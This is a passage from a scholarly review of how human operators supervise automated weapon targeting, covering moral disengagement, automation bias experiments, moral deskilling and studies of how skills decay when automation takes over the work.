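Distance from a target and automation can also occur separately. The gunners were far from their targets, but people had chosen those targets. A sailor may stand beside an automatic gun that selects its own targets. A drone pilot may be thousands of miles from a target and still see it in detail. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) quotes a former commander of a US drone base who put the distance at "18 inches". Evidence that distance dulls conscience therefore does not show that machine recommendations do. A study of the moral buffer has to vary either distance or automation and hold the other constant.

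### Cold violence and hot violence

Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, examine the whole organisation around the operator. They start from the work of Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who studied massacres and named three processes that weaken restraint. Under *authorisation*, people stop judging for themselves because a legitimate authority has approved the violence. *Routinisation* reduces the number of decisions that could raise a moral question and focuses attention on the details of the job. *Dehumanisation* excludes the victims from the people to whom moral rules apply.

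Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons strengthen all three. Software gains authority by appearing neutral and superior, so even a senior officer may hesitate to challenge it. It also dehumanises targets by turning them into patterns in data. Renic and Schwarz think it dehumanises the operator too, because she no longer acts on her own values and assessment of the consequences.

Uncertainty about who somebody is gives people a reason to stop and think, and Renic and Schwarz fear that automated routines will remove such pauses. The operator may treat a score of 94 as an answer, though it is still an estimate. This is their most testable point, because if they are right, she should ask fewer questions about a doubtful vehicle when it comes with a score than when it doesn't.

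Renic and Schwarz support their argument with colonial wars, Nazi mass murder, the American "body count" in Vietnam and the US drone programme, while denying that these are morally equivalent. The cases show that organisations can weaken restraint, but not what automation adds, because none of them involved weapons that chose their own targets. They also selected cases in which restraint failed. Rules of engagement and legal reviews are systems too, and they often prevent violence. Renic and Schwarz accept this, and limit their criticism to an "intensified" form in which classification and efficiency come first.

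The roboticist Ronald Arkin draws a more hopeful conclusion from the history of atrocities. Soldiers commit many war crimes out of fear, anger or revenge, and engineers can build robots without the emotions that, in a phrase Renic and Schwarz quote, "cloud their judgment". A machine that does not fear for its life could also wait longer before firing. Arkin compares robots with real soldiers, whose record is poor. In a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's Office, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines in Iraq said that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

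Renic and Schwarz reply that calm people have also committed terrible crimes. They cite an analysis by Larry Lewis that attributed close to half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification. Removing anger would not correct those mistakes, though better sensors might.

Emotion sometimes prevents killing, too. Bandura recounts how the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saw a terrified woman with a baby and a small child during the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. Thompson landed between the villagers and the American troops, and told his gunner to fire on the troops if they tried to harm the family. A machine without anger would also lack pity, so it would act as Thompson did only if its designers had foreseen the situation and written a rule for it.

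Arkin's claim and the worry about supervisors can both be true. Autonomous weapons could reduce murders committed in rage and increase strikes that nobody thought about. The operator in the command post already has some of the machine's advantages, since nobody is shooting at her. Armies might therefore get part of the benefit Arkin describes by moving people out of danger, without letting software choose the targets.

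### Blame without control, and guilt without fault

When an automated system fails, the operator closest to it can take the blame for something they could hardly control. The anthropologist M. C. Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", because blaming the operator protects the technology and the people who built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

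Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that a person should be able to prevent a failure (the "fail-safe actor"), answer for the attack (the "accountability attractor") and make the moral decision (the "moral agency enactor"). An operator becomes a moral crumple zone when they still have to answer for the attack but lack the time or information to prevent a failure.

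Elish's idea concerns how other people assign blame, so it does not conflict with displacement of responsibility. Investigators may blame an operator too much even if she feels too little responsibility. Expecting blame could make her more careful if she has time to check, but otherwise she may choose whatever is easiest to defend. If investigators question operators who overrode the software more harshly than those who followed it, she has a good reason to approve its recommendations.

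Alexander, a US Navy officer, expects some operators to feel too much responsibility. He calls this "moral enmeshment", in which a person who works closely with a machine may come to feel that its acts are her own. He wants to prepare the military for moral injury, the lasting guilt or shame that can follow when people take part in, witness or fail to prevent something they believe is wrong.

Alexander offers three reasons. The philosopher Bruno Latour held that a person and a tool pursuing a goal act together as a new "collective". Troops who used bomb-disposal robots in Iraq and Afghanistan named them, and sometimes held something like a funeral when one was destroyed. People can also feel remorse for harm beyond their control, as in Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Alexander thinks the owner of a self-driving car would feel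 much the same after a fatal accident, and the operator of an autonomous weapon might too.

Alexander presents this as a theoretical exploration, and his evidence is indirect. Soldiers who mourn a bomb-disposal robot feel attachment to the robot, not guilt about people it killed. Latour's collective is a way of describing action, not of predicting what anyone will feel. The lorry driver is the most persuasive comparison, but he saw the child, and the operator may never see whom the drones hit.

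Enmeshment and disengagement may also affect the same person at different times. Alexander quotes the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who thinks that many troops who fight from a distance may not come to terms with it until long after their service. An operator could approve strikes with little thought for two years and feel terrible about them ten years later. Her guilt would matter for her health, but it would not show that she had checked the targets carefully.

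### The hard cases without the practice

An operator with a working conscience still needs to recognise a mistake. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why operators might be unable to do so. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits.

Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they can't. They also expect her to take over when the system fails. The job needs the most skill then, but the machine has been doing the routine work that would have kept her in practice.

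Bainbridge described several ways in which operators lose ability. Their manual skills lose their timing. Knowledge becomes harder to recall the less a person uses it, and it develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a current picture of the process. Workers in manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a supervisor who has to take over within seconds cannot do that. Bainbridge also mentioned a concern that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned through manual control. In that case, the problem would become serious only with the next generation of operators.

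Watching is also hard. Citing research on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If the computer processes more information than a person can, and faster, nobody can check in real time how it reached its result. The operator in the command post cannot retrace how the video and radio signals produced a score of 94, so she can judge only whether the score looks acceptable.

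Better software gives operators less practice at dealing with its errors. Suppose the operator sees 50 proposals a shift and works 200 shifts a year, or 30,000 proposals in a three-year posting. If the software is wrong once in 10,000 proposals, she will see an average of three errors. If engineers cut the error rate to a tenth of that, the average falls to 0.3, and about 74 percent of operators will finish their posting without seeing any. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

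The problem can be worse with weapons than in a factory because the operator gets poor feedback. A plant operator who makes a mistake sees a gauge move, but a weapon operator who approves the wrong lorry as a target may hear only that the strike destroyed it. If she rejects a lorry, she may never find out whether it was carrying shells.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on simulators. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted the training to teach general strategies. She thought failures that develop within seconds needed a reliable automatic response. If designers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Her standard is stricter than the US directive, which sets no minimum reaction time.

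She does not estimate how fast skill fades, which retention studies would have to measure. Her argument also applies only to skills that the operator may still need. For example, forgetting how to plot a radar track by hand does no harm if nobody will have to do it again.

### Three different losses

People can lose several kinds of skill to a machine, and evidence about one kind is weak evidence about another.

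| | Technical skill | Tactical judgment | Moral skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it involves | Operating equipment and reading its data | Working out what a situation means and what to do | Noticing what matters morally, weighing it and acting on it |
| Example | Telling from raw radar data that an aircraft is climbing | Realising that it is probably a delayed airliner | Refusing to fire while that remains possible, despite pressure |
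| Useful practice | Repeated drills with the labels off | Varied exercises against a thinking opponent | Real or realistic dilemmas, discussed with experienced people |
| Feedback | Fast and clear | Slower, and sometimes disputed | Slow, and often without an agreed answer |
| Possible test | Speed and errors | Decisions in unfamiliar scenarios | Problems noticed, reasons given and willingness to refuse |

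An operator can lose conscience, technical skill or moral skill and keep the other two. For example, she may read radar perfectly but never ask whether an attack is justified, or be deeply conscientious but mistake an airliner for a fighter. Drills could restore her technical skill fairly quickly but would do little for her moral skill.

### Vallor's argument about moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea of deskilling to morality. The term came from Harry Braverman, who wrote in 1974 about factory workers whose expertise lost its value as managers reorganised and automated production. Vallor combined this with Aristotle's view that people become virtuous through habit. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, defends her argument, which one can set out in four steps:

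1. Military virtues depend on moral skills, such as noticing what is morally important in a situation and judging how to respond.
2. People acquire these skills through repeated practice, with feedback on how they did.
3. Autonomous weapons take over many of the occasions on which soldiers would practise.
4. Soldiers who lose those occasions will therefore fail to form the skills, or will gradually lose them.

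The second step is plausible, though moral feedback, which comes mainly from comrades, commanders and a person's own reflection, is harder to get than feedback on marksmanship. The third step depends on the weapon. Software that chooses vehicles with people inside as targets removes many more moral decisions than a gun that shoots down missiles, which removes hardly any because shooting down a missile is rarely a hard moral choice.

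The conclusion also depends on nothing else giving soldiers enough moral practice. Soldiers make moral decisions when they guard prisoners, search houses, deal with frightened civilians or report a friend's misconduct. Most rarely decide to kill anyone, so if only lethal decisions built moral skill, few soldiers would ever have had much of it. Vallor's argument is therefore strongest for people who spend their whole career at a console and have few other moral decisions to make.

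Approving a target can count as practice in moral judgment if the operator considers whether the attack is right. If she has displaced her responsibility onto the software, she gets no practice even though she makes hundreds of decisions. Moral disengagement could therefore lead to moral deskilling.

Nigel Biggar thinks that soldiers who work with AI will be "differently skilled", with new abilities replacing old ones. Güneysu fairly replies that a new skill can still be a lesser one. Guha and Galliott call Vallor's expectation "speculatively observed", and Güneysu responds that researchers have documented deskilling in civilian occupations such as nursing. The nursing evidence shows that technology can break up skilled work, but not that nurses became worse at moral judgment. Güneysu also sees early signs of moral deskilling among Israeli troops in Gaza, but acknowledges that further research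 must determine how much of the dehumanisation is due to AI.

Vallor did not regard moral deskilling as inevitable. In a 2015 article, she called the effect of new technology on character ambiguous, because machines might also help people develop moral skills. The military writer Christian Brose, quoted by Alexander, similarly thinks that machines could take over technical tasks and let more people concentrate on the ethics of war.

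Upskilling the operator in the command post might mean giving her software that hides its score until she has made her own assessment, prompts her for her reasons and later shows her what the strike did. It would also require time. If the software cuts the work on each target from ten minutes to two, she could spend the other eight thinking about whether to attack, but her commander could instead use the time saved to give her five times as many targets.

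### What would confirm or refute each mechanism

A wrong approval does not by itself show why the operator made it. Suppose the software proposes a farm lorry as a target, and the picture is clear enough for a skilled person to recognise it. If the operator approves it because of automation bias, learning that the software has recently made several mistakes should make her look harder. If she does not feel responsible, telling her that she will have to justify the strike in person should help. If she can no longer interpret such pictures, neither will help, and she needs practice. But an experiment Cummings cites found that accountability also reduces automation bias, so researchers have to measure separately how responsible operators feel.

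The table gives one finding for and one against each mechanism. "Doubtful targets" are proposed targets for which the evidence is too weak to justify an attack.

| Mechanism | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Operators approve more doubtful targets after a stirring account of the cause | They demand the same evidence whatever they have heard |
| Euphemistic labelling | Blander wording on the same screen raises approvals of doubtful targets | Wording makes no difference |
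| Displacement of responsibility | Operators feel less responsible, and check less, when an authority or software proposes the target | The source of the proposal makes no difference |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Each person checks less when others check too | Each person checks as carefully as when alone |
| Disregard of consequences | Seeing the results of strikes makes operators check later targets more carefully | Seeing results changes nothing |
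| Dehumanisation | Showing the people in a vehicle makes operators reject more doubtful targets | Operators reject as many when they see only an icon |
| Moral buffer | At a fixed distance, a more automated interface lowers felt responsibility | Only distance has an effect |
| Systematic killing | Standards of evidence slip as attacks become routine, though the rules stay the same | Standards hold or improve |
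| Bainbridge's ironies | Operators who only monitor take over less well than those who also practise by hand | Both groups take over equally well |
| Moral deskilling | People who have long worked with the software notice fewer moral problems without it than similar people who have not | Both groups notice as many |
| Moral crumple zone | Investigators blame operators who could not have prevented the failure | Blame matches the control each person had |
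| Moral enmeshment | Operators feel guilty about harm by the machine that they could not have prevented | They feel guilty only about their own decisions |
| Arkin's claim | In comparable fighting, autonomous weapons make fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers do | They make as many or more |

Laboratories can test many of these mechanisms in an afternoon with volunteers and imaginary targets, but testing moral deskilling would take years. Researchers would have to follow similar recruits who trained with and without the software, then test both groups without it. They would have to measure the recruits before training began, because armies may assign different kinds of people to consoles and to infantry units. They would also need to agree on what counts as good moral judgment in a scenario where experienced officers disagree about the right answer.

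## Experiments on deference, distance and responsibility

Experimenters can test in a laboratory whether people notice wrong targeting recommendations, which nobody can do with a crew during a war. The experimenters know which recommendations are wrong and can vary one condition at a time. But the targets are imaginary, and the participants have usually never operated a weapon.

### Choosing a missile from a ranked list

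Mary Cummings, who proposed the idea of the moral buffer, also tested automation bias in a job that the US Navy was about to create. The Tomahawk cruise missile has a range of about 1,000 miles, and a new version would let an operator redirect it in flight. If an enemy missile launcher suddenly appeared, the operator would have to choose which missile in flight to redirect. For *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 undergraduates to make that choice on paper.

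After about 90 minutes of training, each student worked through two scenarios with a printed table of the missiles that could reach the new target. In one scenario, the table also ranked three of the missiles by how well they fitted the target. For half of the students, the recommended missile was the wrong choice because of a piece of intelligence that the ranking did not include.

Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, whether it was right or wrong. The ranking did not make them more accurate overall, and students given a wrong recommendation made more mistakes than students given a correct one. This is only modest evidence of automation bias, because each student gave just one answer with the ranking. The statistical test is also designed for paired answers from the same people, but different students appear to have received the right and wrong recommendations.

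Cummings and Guerlain still changed their design because of the result. In their next prototype, the computer would rule out missiles that could not do the job, such as those that lacked fuel, but would not rank the rest.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Michael Horowitz also worked on the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09.) Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They learned three identifying features, such as tail shape, and practised on five aircraft with feedback.

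In each of ten test rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft with some features hidden. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

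People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge of a technology become overconfident about it, while those who know more recognize its limits.

The main weakness of this curve is that it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a high rate does not necessarily show automation bias. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice aircraft, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests.

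In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To isolate automation bias, they looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of adopting its answer, compared with 18.2 percent for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex.

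The lower figures that Kahn and colleagues emphasise, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure probably includes many rounds in which the AI merely confirmed a correct answer, so there was nothing to change. The analysis has 1,592 trials, which supports this interpretation, because 702 people with five easier rounds each and a four in nine chance of AI advice would produce about 1,560 trials. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often cadets distrust good advice.

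The difference in automation bias is more convincing, but West Point's training may not be the cause. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more familiar. They also did much better in practice, getting 77 percent correct compared with the public's 52 percent. Adjusting for practice scores only partly accounts for these differences, because the groups may differ in motivation and other ways that nobody measured.

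### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much more deference in a simulated drone mission. In their study, 135 students worked with a life-sized robot or a projection of one, and another 423 people took part online. Before the task, participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

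In each of 12 rounds, eight aerial pictures appeared for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard the robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them in half of the rounds, regardless of who was right.

When the robot disagreed, students reversed their answer 58 percent of the time and online participants 67 percent. The students' accuracy in those rounds fell from about 72 percent to 54 percent, and the online participants' from 65 percent to 41 percent. The robot's human appearance made little difference, as online participants reversed their answer 65 percent of the time even when a plain machine gave its verdict in a text box.

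Reversing an answer is not always irrational. Suppose a person is right with probability p, the robot is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. If they disagree on a question with two possible answers, one of them must be right, and the probability that it is the robot is

r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

When a person and the robot disagree, the robot is more likely to be right if it is more accurate than the person, so a person who thinks the robot is better at the task should switch to its answer. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85. But the robot was right half the time and they were right 65 percent of the time, so when they disagreed, it had only a 35 percent chance of being right. They never learned whether an answer was correct, so they had little chance to discover their mistake.

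People who switched had also been less sure of their first answer. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, people average a machine's judgment with their own. Someone who does this will switch whenever the machine seems surer than they are, even if they have no special respect for machines. Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show that participants deferred to the robot because it was a machine. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, advice from a well-tested human analyst changed the most answers.

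The task's greatest weakness as a model of military supervision is that it tested memory. The symbol had disappeared by the time the robot disagreed, so participants could not look again. A supervisor who can replay a video or check a radar track has a way to resolve the disagreement.

### Three months with an adviser

Most experiments on advice last less than an hour. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets in a command simulation. They randomly assigned 41 cadets to a humanoid robot and 21 to a human.

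At the end, the cadets faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. Their options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, which would cause about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, which would cause about 4 million. After each cadet had chosen, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and the share was almost identical in the two groups. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

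The cadets' moral judgments were therefore easy to change, but the experiment does not show that they followed the adviser blindly. The recommendations raised considerations that a thoughtful person might want to weigh, and there was no control group that reconsidered its answer without advice. Results were similar for robot and human advisers, but the groups were so small that the true shares of cadets who change their minds could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction.

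### Distance, orders and delegation

Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested whether distance makes killing easier, using ladybirds and a fake machine that only appeared to kill them. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that people in the same room as the insects tried to kill fewer than people who operated the machine remotely. Believing that the machine was in another state rather than another room did not significantly increase the number. Rutchick and colleagues concluded that psychological remoteness matters more than the distance in miles.

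This experiment varied distance but did not let the machine select targets, so it tested remote control, not automation. If the result applies to drones, most of the effect would come from removing the operator from the scene, and moving the operator from a nearby base to another continent would add little. But people may kill an insect more readily by remote control because they feel less disgust, not because of moral disengagement.

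In experiments that involve real pain, Emilie Caspar measures people's sense of agency, which is the feeling that their own action caused an outcome. A participant presses a key, a tone follows a fraction of a second later, and the participant estimates the interval. People tend to judge the interval as shorter when they feel that they caused the tone. In a 2016 experiment by Caspar and colleagues, civilian volunteers gave each other painful shocks for small sums of money. They judged the interval as longer when the experimenter had ordered them to press the key than when they had chosen freely, which suggests that orders weakened their sense of agency.

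In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) gave a similar task to junior officer cadets, senior officer cadets and privates. Working in a strict hierarchy seemed to weaken the sense of agency, even for free choices, but senior cadets showed a stronger one than junior cadets. Training for command may strengthen it. However, the study compared different people and did not follow the same ones through training, so it is also possible that people with a weak sense of agency are less likely to become senior cadets.

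An interval estimate measures responsibility indirectly, so it is useful that Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*, also asked participants in a similar experiment how much control they felt. In both studies people gave the orders, so the results apply to software only if operators experience its recommendations as orders.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what people ask machines to do for them. In their main task, participants earned more money by reporting a higher die roll. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the roll themselves, compared with about 75 percent when they had to give a machine explicit rules and between 12 and 16 percent when they could set it a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

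The vagueness of the instruction seems to matter more than the delegation itself. An operator who approves one vehicle at a time is more like the participants who wrote explicit rules, while a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area with a broad objective is closer to those who set a goal. However, cheating on a die roll earns a little money and injures nobody, so the experiment cannot show that commanders would be as careless with lives.

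Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more in a game about avoiding a shared loss when they delegated to artificial agents, possibly because they had to commit to a plan in advance. That is an argument for setting a weapon's limits before a battle.

None of these experiments measures moral disengagement, because none shows that people broke their own moral standards without condemning themselves for it. The table shows how close each experiment comes. It also includes another experiment, described in Nautilus, in which people playing a money game shared less with a partner whose face was blurred.

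| Experiment | What it measured | Relation to moral disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Rutchick, insects | Number of apparent killings | Close: harmful behaviour, but no measure of conscience |
| Caspar and colleagues, shocks | Judged interval between action and outcome | Close: part of feeling responsible |
| Köbis and colleagues, die rolls | Requests for dishonesty | Close: rule-breaking, but no measure of guilt |
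| Blurred faces | Money shared | Close: the researchers infer disengagement from selfishness |
| Tossell and colleagues, war dilemma | Change in a moral judgment | Distant: persuasion |
| Holbrook and colleagues, drone task | Reversals after disagreement | Distant: deference to advice |
| Horowitz and Kahn, aircraft | Changes of answer after advice | Distant: deference to advice |

Participants in the drone task were less willing to reverse a judgment that people were civilians than a judgment that they were enemies. This is some evidence that they still cared about whom they killed even though they deferred to the robot, which supports treating automation bias and moral disengagement as separate problems.

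### Remedies and where they failed

Telling people that a machine is fallible does not seem to be enough to stop them deferring to it. Holbrook and colleagues' robot introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the final decision was theirs, yet participants gave way in most disagreements. More specific information about reliability had mixed results. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young, university-educated members of the public changed theirs almost equally often for both. These descriptions covered the adviser as a whole, and a score for each target could help more if it is accurate.

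Requiring people to judge before they see the machine's advice is a popular proposal. Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments did this, and many still abandoned correct answers. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so judging first may still have reduced the bias. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that forced people to think, such as a delay before the advice, reduced overreliance. A delay is less practical when a missile is ten seconds away.

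In an experiment that Cummings discusses, students who had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer automation errors. But when Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tried to make airline pilots accountable in a 1998 simulator study, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though this was a correlation, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. The study suggests that a rule about who answers for an attack will not by itself make a crew check the automation.

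Training can include examples of the machine getting things wrong. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 24 people who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly, though the researchers warned that such training might not eliminate the risk. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Planting a few errors in routine work might therefore keep operators alert, provided that none can lead to a real attack.

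A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that explanations of an AI's output can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. It also found that the best designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

Designers can also remove the recommendation, as Cummings and Guerlain did. They drew on a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which those with a decision aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was right and worse when it was wrong. Showing only the state of the aircraft avoids the harm from bad advice but gives up the benefit of good advice. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of case studies from a research centre at Georgetown University, also found that interfaces contribute to bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends qualification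 standards for users' understanding of a system, which would resemble the certification that Directive 3000.09 already requires.

### What partial checking lets through

An operator with many recommendations to approve may check only some of them. Suppose software proposes 200 targets a day and 10 of them (5 percent) are wrong. The operator properly checks 30 percent of the targets, chosen at random, and approves the rest unseen. When she checks a wrong target, she notices the error 80 percent of the time.

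She catches 10 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 2.4 errors on an average day and approves the other 7.6. In general, if there are N targets, a share e are wrong, she checks a share c and detects a share d of the errors she checks, the number that get through is

N × e × (1 − c × d)

If she never rejects a correct target, about 3.8 percent of the targets she approves are wrong, compared with 5 percent without a supervisor. The table compares this with other ways of working, and all its figures are invented.

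| How she works | Errors caught | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|
| Checks 30% at random | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Checks 60%, but in her haste notices only 50% of the errors she looks at | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Checks the 30% with the lowest confidence scores, which include 70% of the errors | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Does the same, but an enemy's decoys get high scores, so the low scores include only 10% of the errors | 0.8 | 9.2 |
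| Checks 30% at random, but gives way to the software on 60% of the errors she notices | about 1.0 | about 9.0 |

Doubling the number of checks barely helps if each one becomes hastier. Using the software's confidence scores to choose which targets to check helps a great deal when the errors have low scores, but it is worse than checking at random when an enemy can fool the software into being confident. The last row uses a rate of deference close to the one in the drone experiment. An operator who defers that often approves nearly as many wrong targets as she would without checking any.

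### From volunteers to crews under fire

Wrong advice leads people to make wrong decisions they would otherwise have avoided, and this is the finding most likely to apply to trained crews. It appears among students, online volunteers and professional pilots, in quite different tasks, but the rate in one setting does not carry over to another. Wrong AI advice changed about 8 percent of cadets' decisions in the easier aircraft rounds, while online participants reversed 67 percent of their answers when a robot giving random advice disagreed with them. Much of that difference probably comes from the task, since the cadets could check the picture and the online participants could not. An operator with clear video may behave more like the cadets, and one with a few seconds of blurred footage more like the online participants.

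The laboratory results may be too optimistic because the tasks were short. In the aircraft and drone tasks, volunteers completed ten or twelve rounds, and the advice was wrong about half the time. A crew may see months of correct labels before a wrong one, and long runs of correct advice tend to increase automation bias. But crews also have colleagues, several sensors and rules for doubtful cases, which the volunteers lacked.

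Danger could make crews more or less willing to trust a machine. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stress increases trust, but their own task was not particularly stressful. Crew members may accept a hostile label quickly if they fear being killed, or check it again if they fear killing someone on their own side. A seven-second time limit imitates the hurry of combat but not the fear. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, who tested a decision aid with eight expert US Navy tactical officers, reported that even experienced decision-makers periodically lost track of the situation in demanding simulated scenarios.

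None of the weapon-related experiments tested a supervisor on the loop, who has to notice a mistake without being asked for a decision. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure these errors of omission. The drone task could not measure them either.

The results on responsibility are harder to apply to weapons crews than those on deference. Caspar and colleagues came closest to a crew's situation, because they tested soldiers who believed they were causing real pain, but no machine took part in the decision. A more direct test would put serving crews in a simulator for several weeks, with some selecting targets themselves and others supervising software that selected them.

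## Studies of skill loss under automation

An experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot show whether supervisors lose skill over months or years. Psychologists have long studied the simpler question of how well people perform a task after a period without doing it. More recently, researchers have tested airline pilots and doctors who do their jobs regularly but leave part of the work to a machine. Weapon supervisors are more like these pilots and doctors than like people who have stopped altogether, but hardly anyone seems to have tested weapon supervisors.

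### How fast unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from earlier studies. In a typical study, people learned a task, took a test, went without practice for a while and took the test again. Arthur and colleagues expressed the change as an effect size:

d = (later average − average just after training) / standard deviation

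The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary between people. The last column of the table converts each effect size into the percentage of newly trained people that the average person would still outperform after the break, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Time without practice | Results | Effect size | Newly trained people outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | 0.02 | 51% |
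| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 | 16% |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 | 6% |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 | 18% |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 | 26% |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 | 8% |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 | 15% |
| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.27 | 10% |

People clearly lose a lot of skill, but the table does not show how the loss develops over time. Its figures seem to show more skill after two months without practice than after two weeks, because each row combines different studies of different tasks, and half of all the results come from breaks of a week or less. The article's summary gives −1.4 for breaks of over a year, which does not match its own table. The article also misreads that figure as performance at less than 92 percent of the earlier level, which understates the loss. An effect size of −1.4 means that the average person does worse after the break than about 92 percent of people fresh from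 training.

Cognitive tasks, which involve perception, problem-solving and decisions, showed more loss (−1.15) than physical ones (−0.75), and accuracy suffered more than speed (−1.00 against −0.32). Both results are discouraging for weapon supervisors, who mostly have to make accurate judgments. But Arthur and colleagues pooled all lengths of break for these comparisons, so longer breaks in some groups of studies could explain part of the differences. Most of the results also came from laboratories.

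A later synthesis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports on procedural skills with a physical component. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. If the monthly rate applied to weapon crews, a crew that never used a skill between courses would lose nearly one standard deviation of accuracy between yearly courses and about a quarter of one between quarterly courses.

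That calculation is only a rough guide. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, an analysis of 111 results, found a much smaller average loss (−0.38) and no clear linear relationship with the length of the break. The right interval for refresher training probably depends on the task, so a service would have to measure it for each job. All three analyses concern skills that people had stopped using, whereas a supervisor still watches a machine do the task, which might keep some of the knowledge fresh.

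### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Aviation researchers noticed early that different parts of a pilot's skill fade at different rates. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and at other mental tasks.

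In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same pattern in pilots who regularly fly with automation. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, and all said they had practised flying by hand extensively in their early training. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director, which shows what control movements to make, and then by hand without one.

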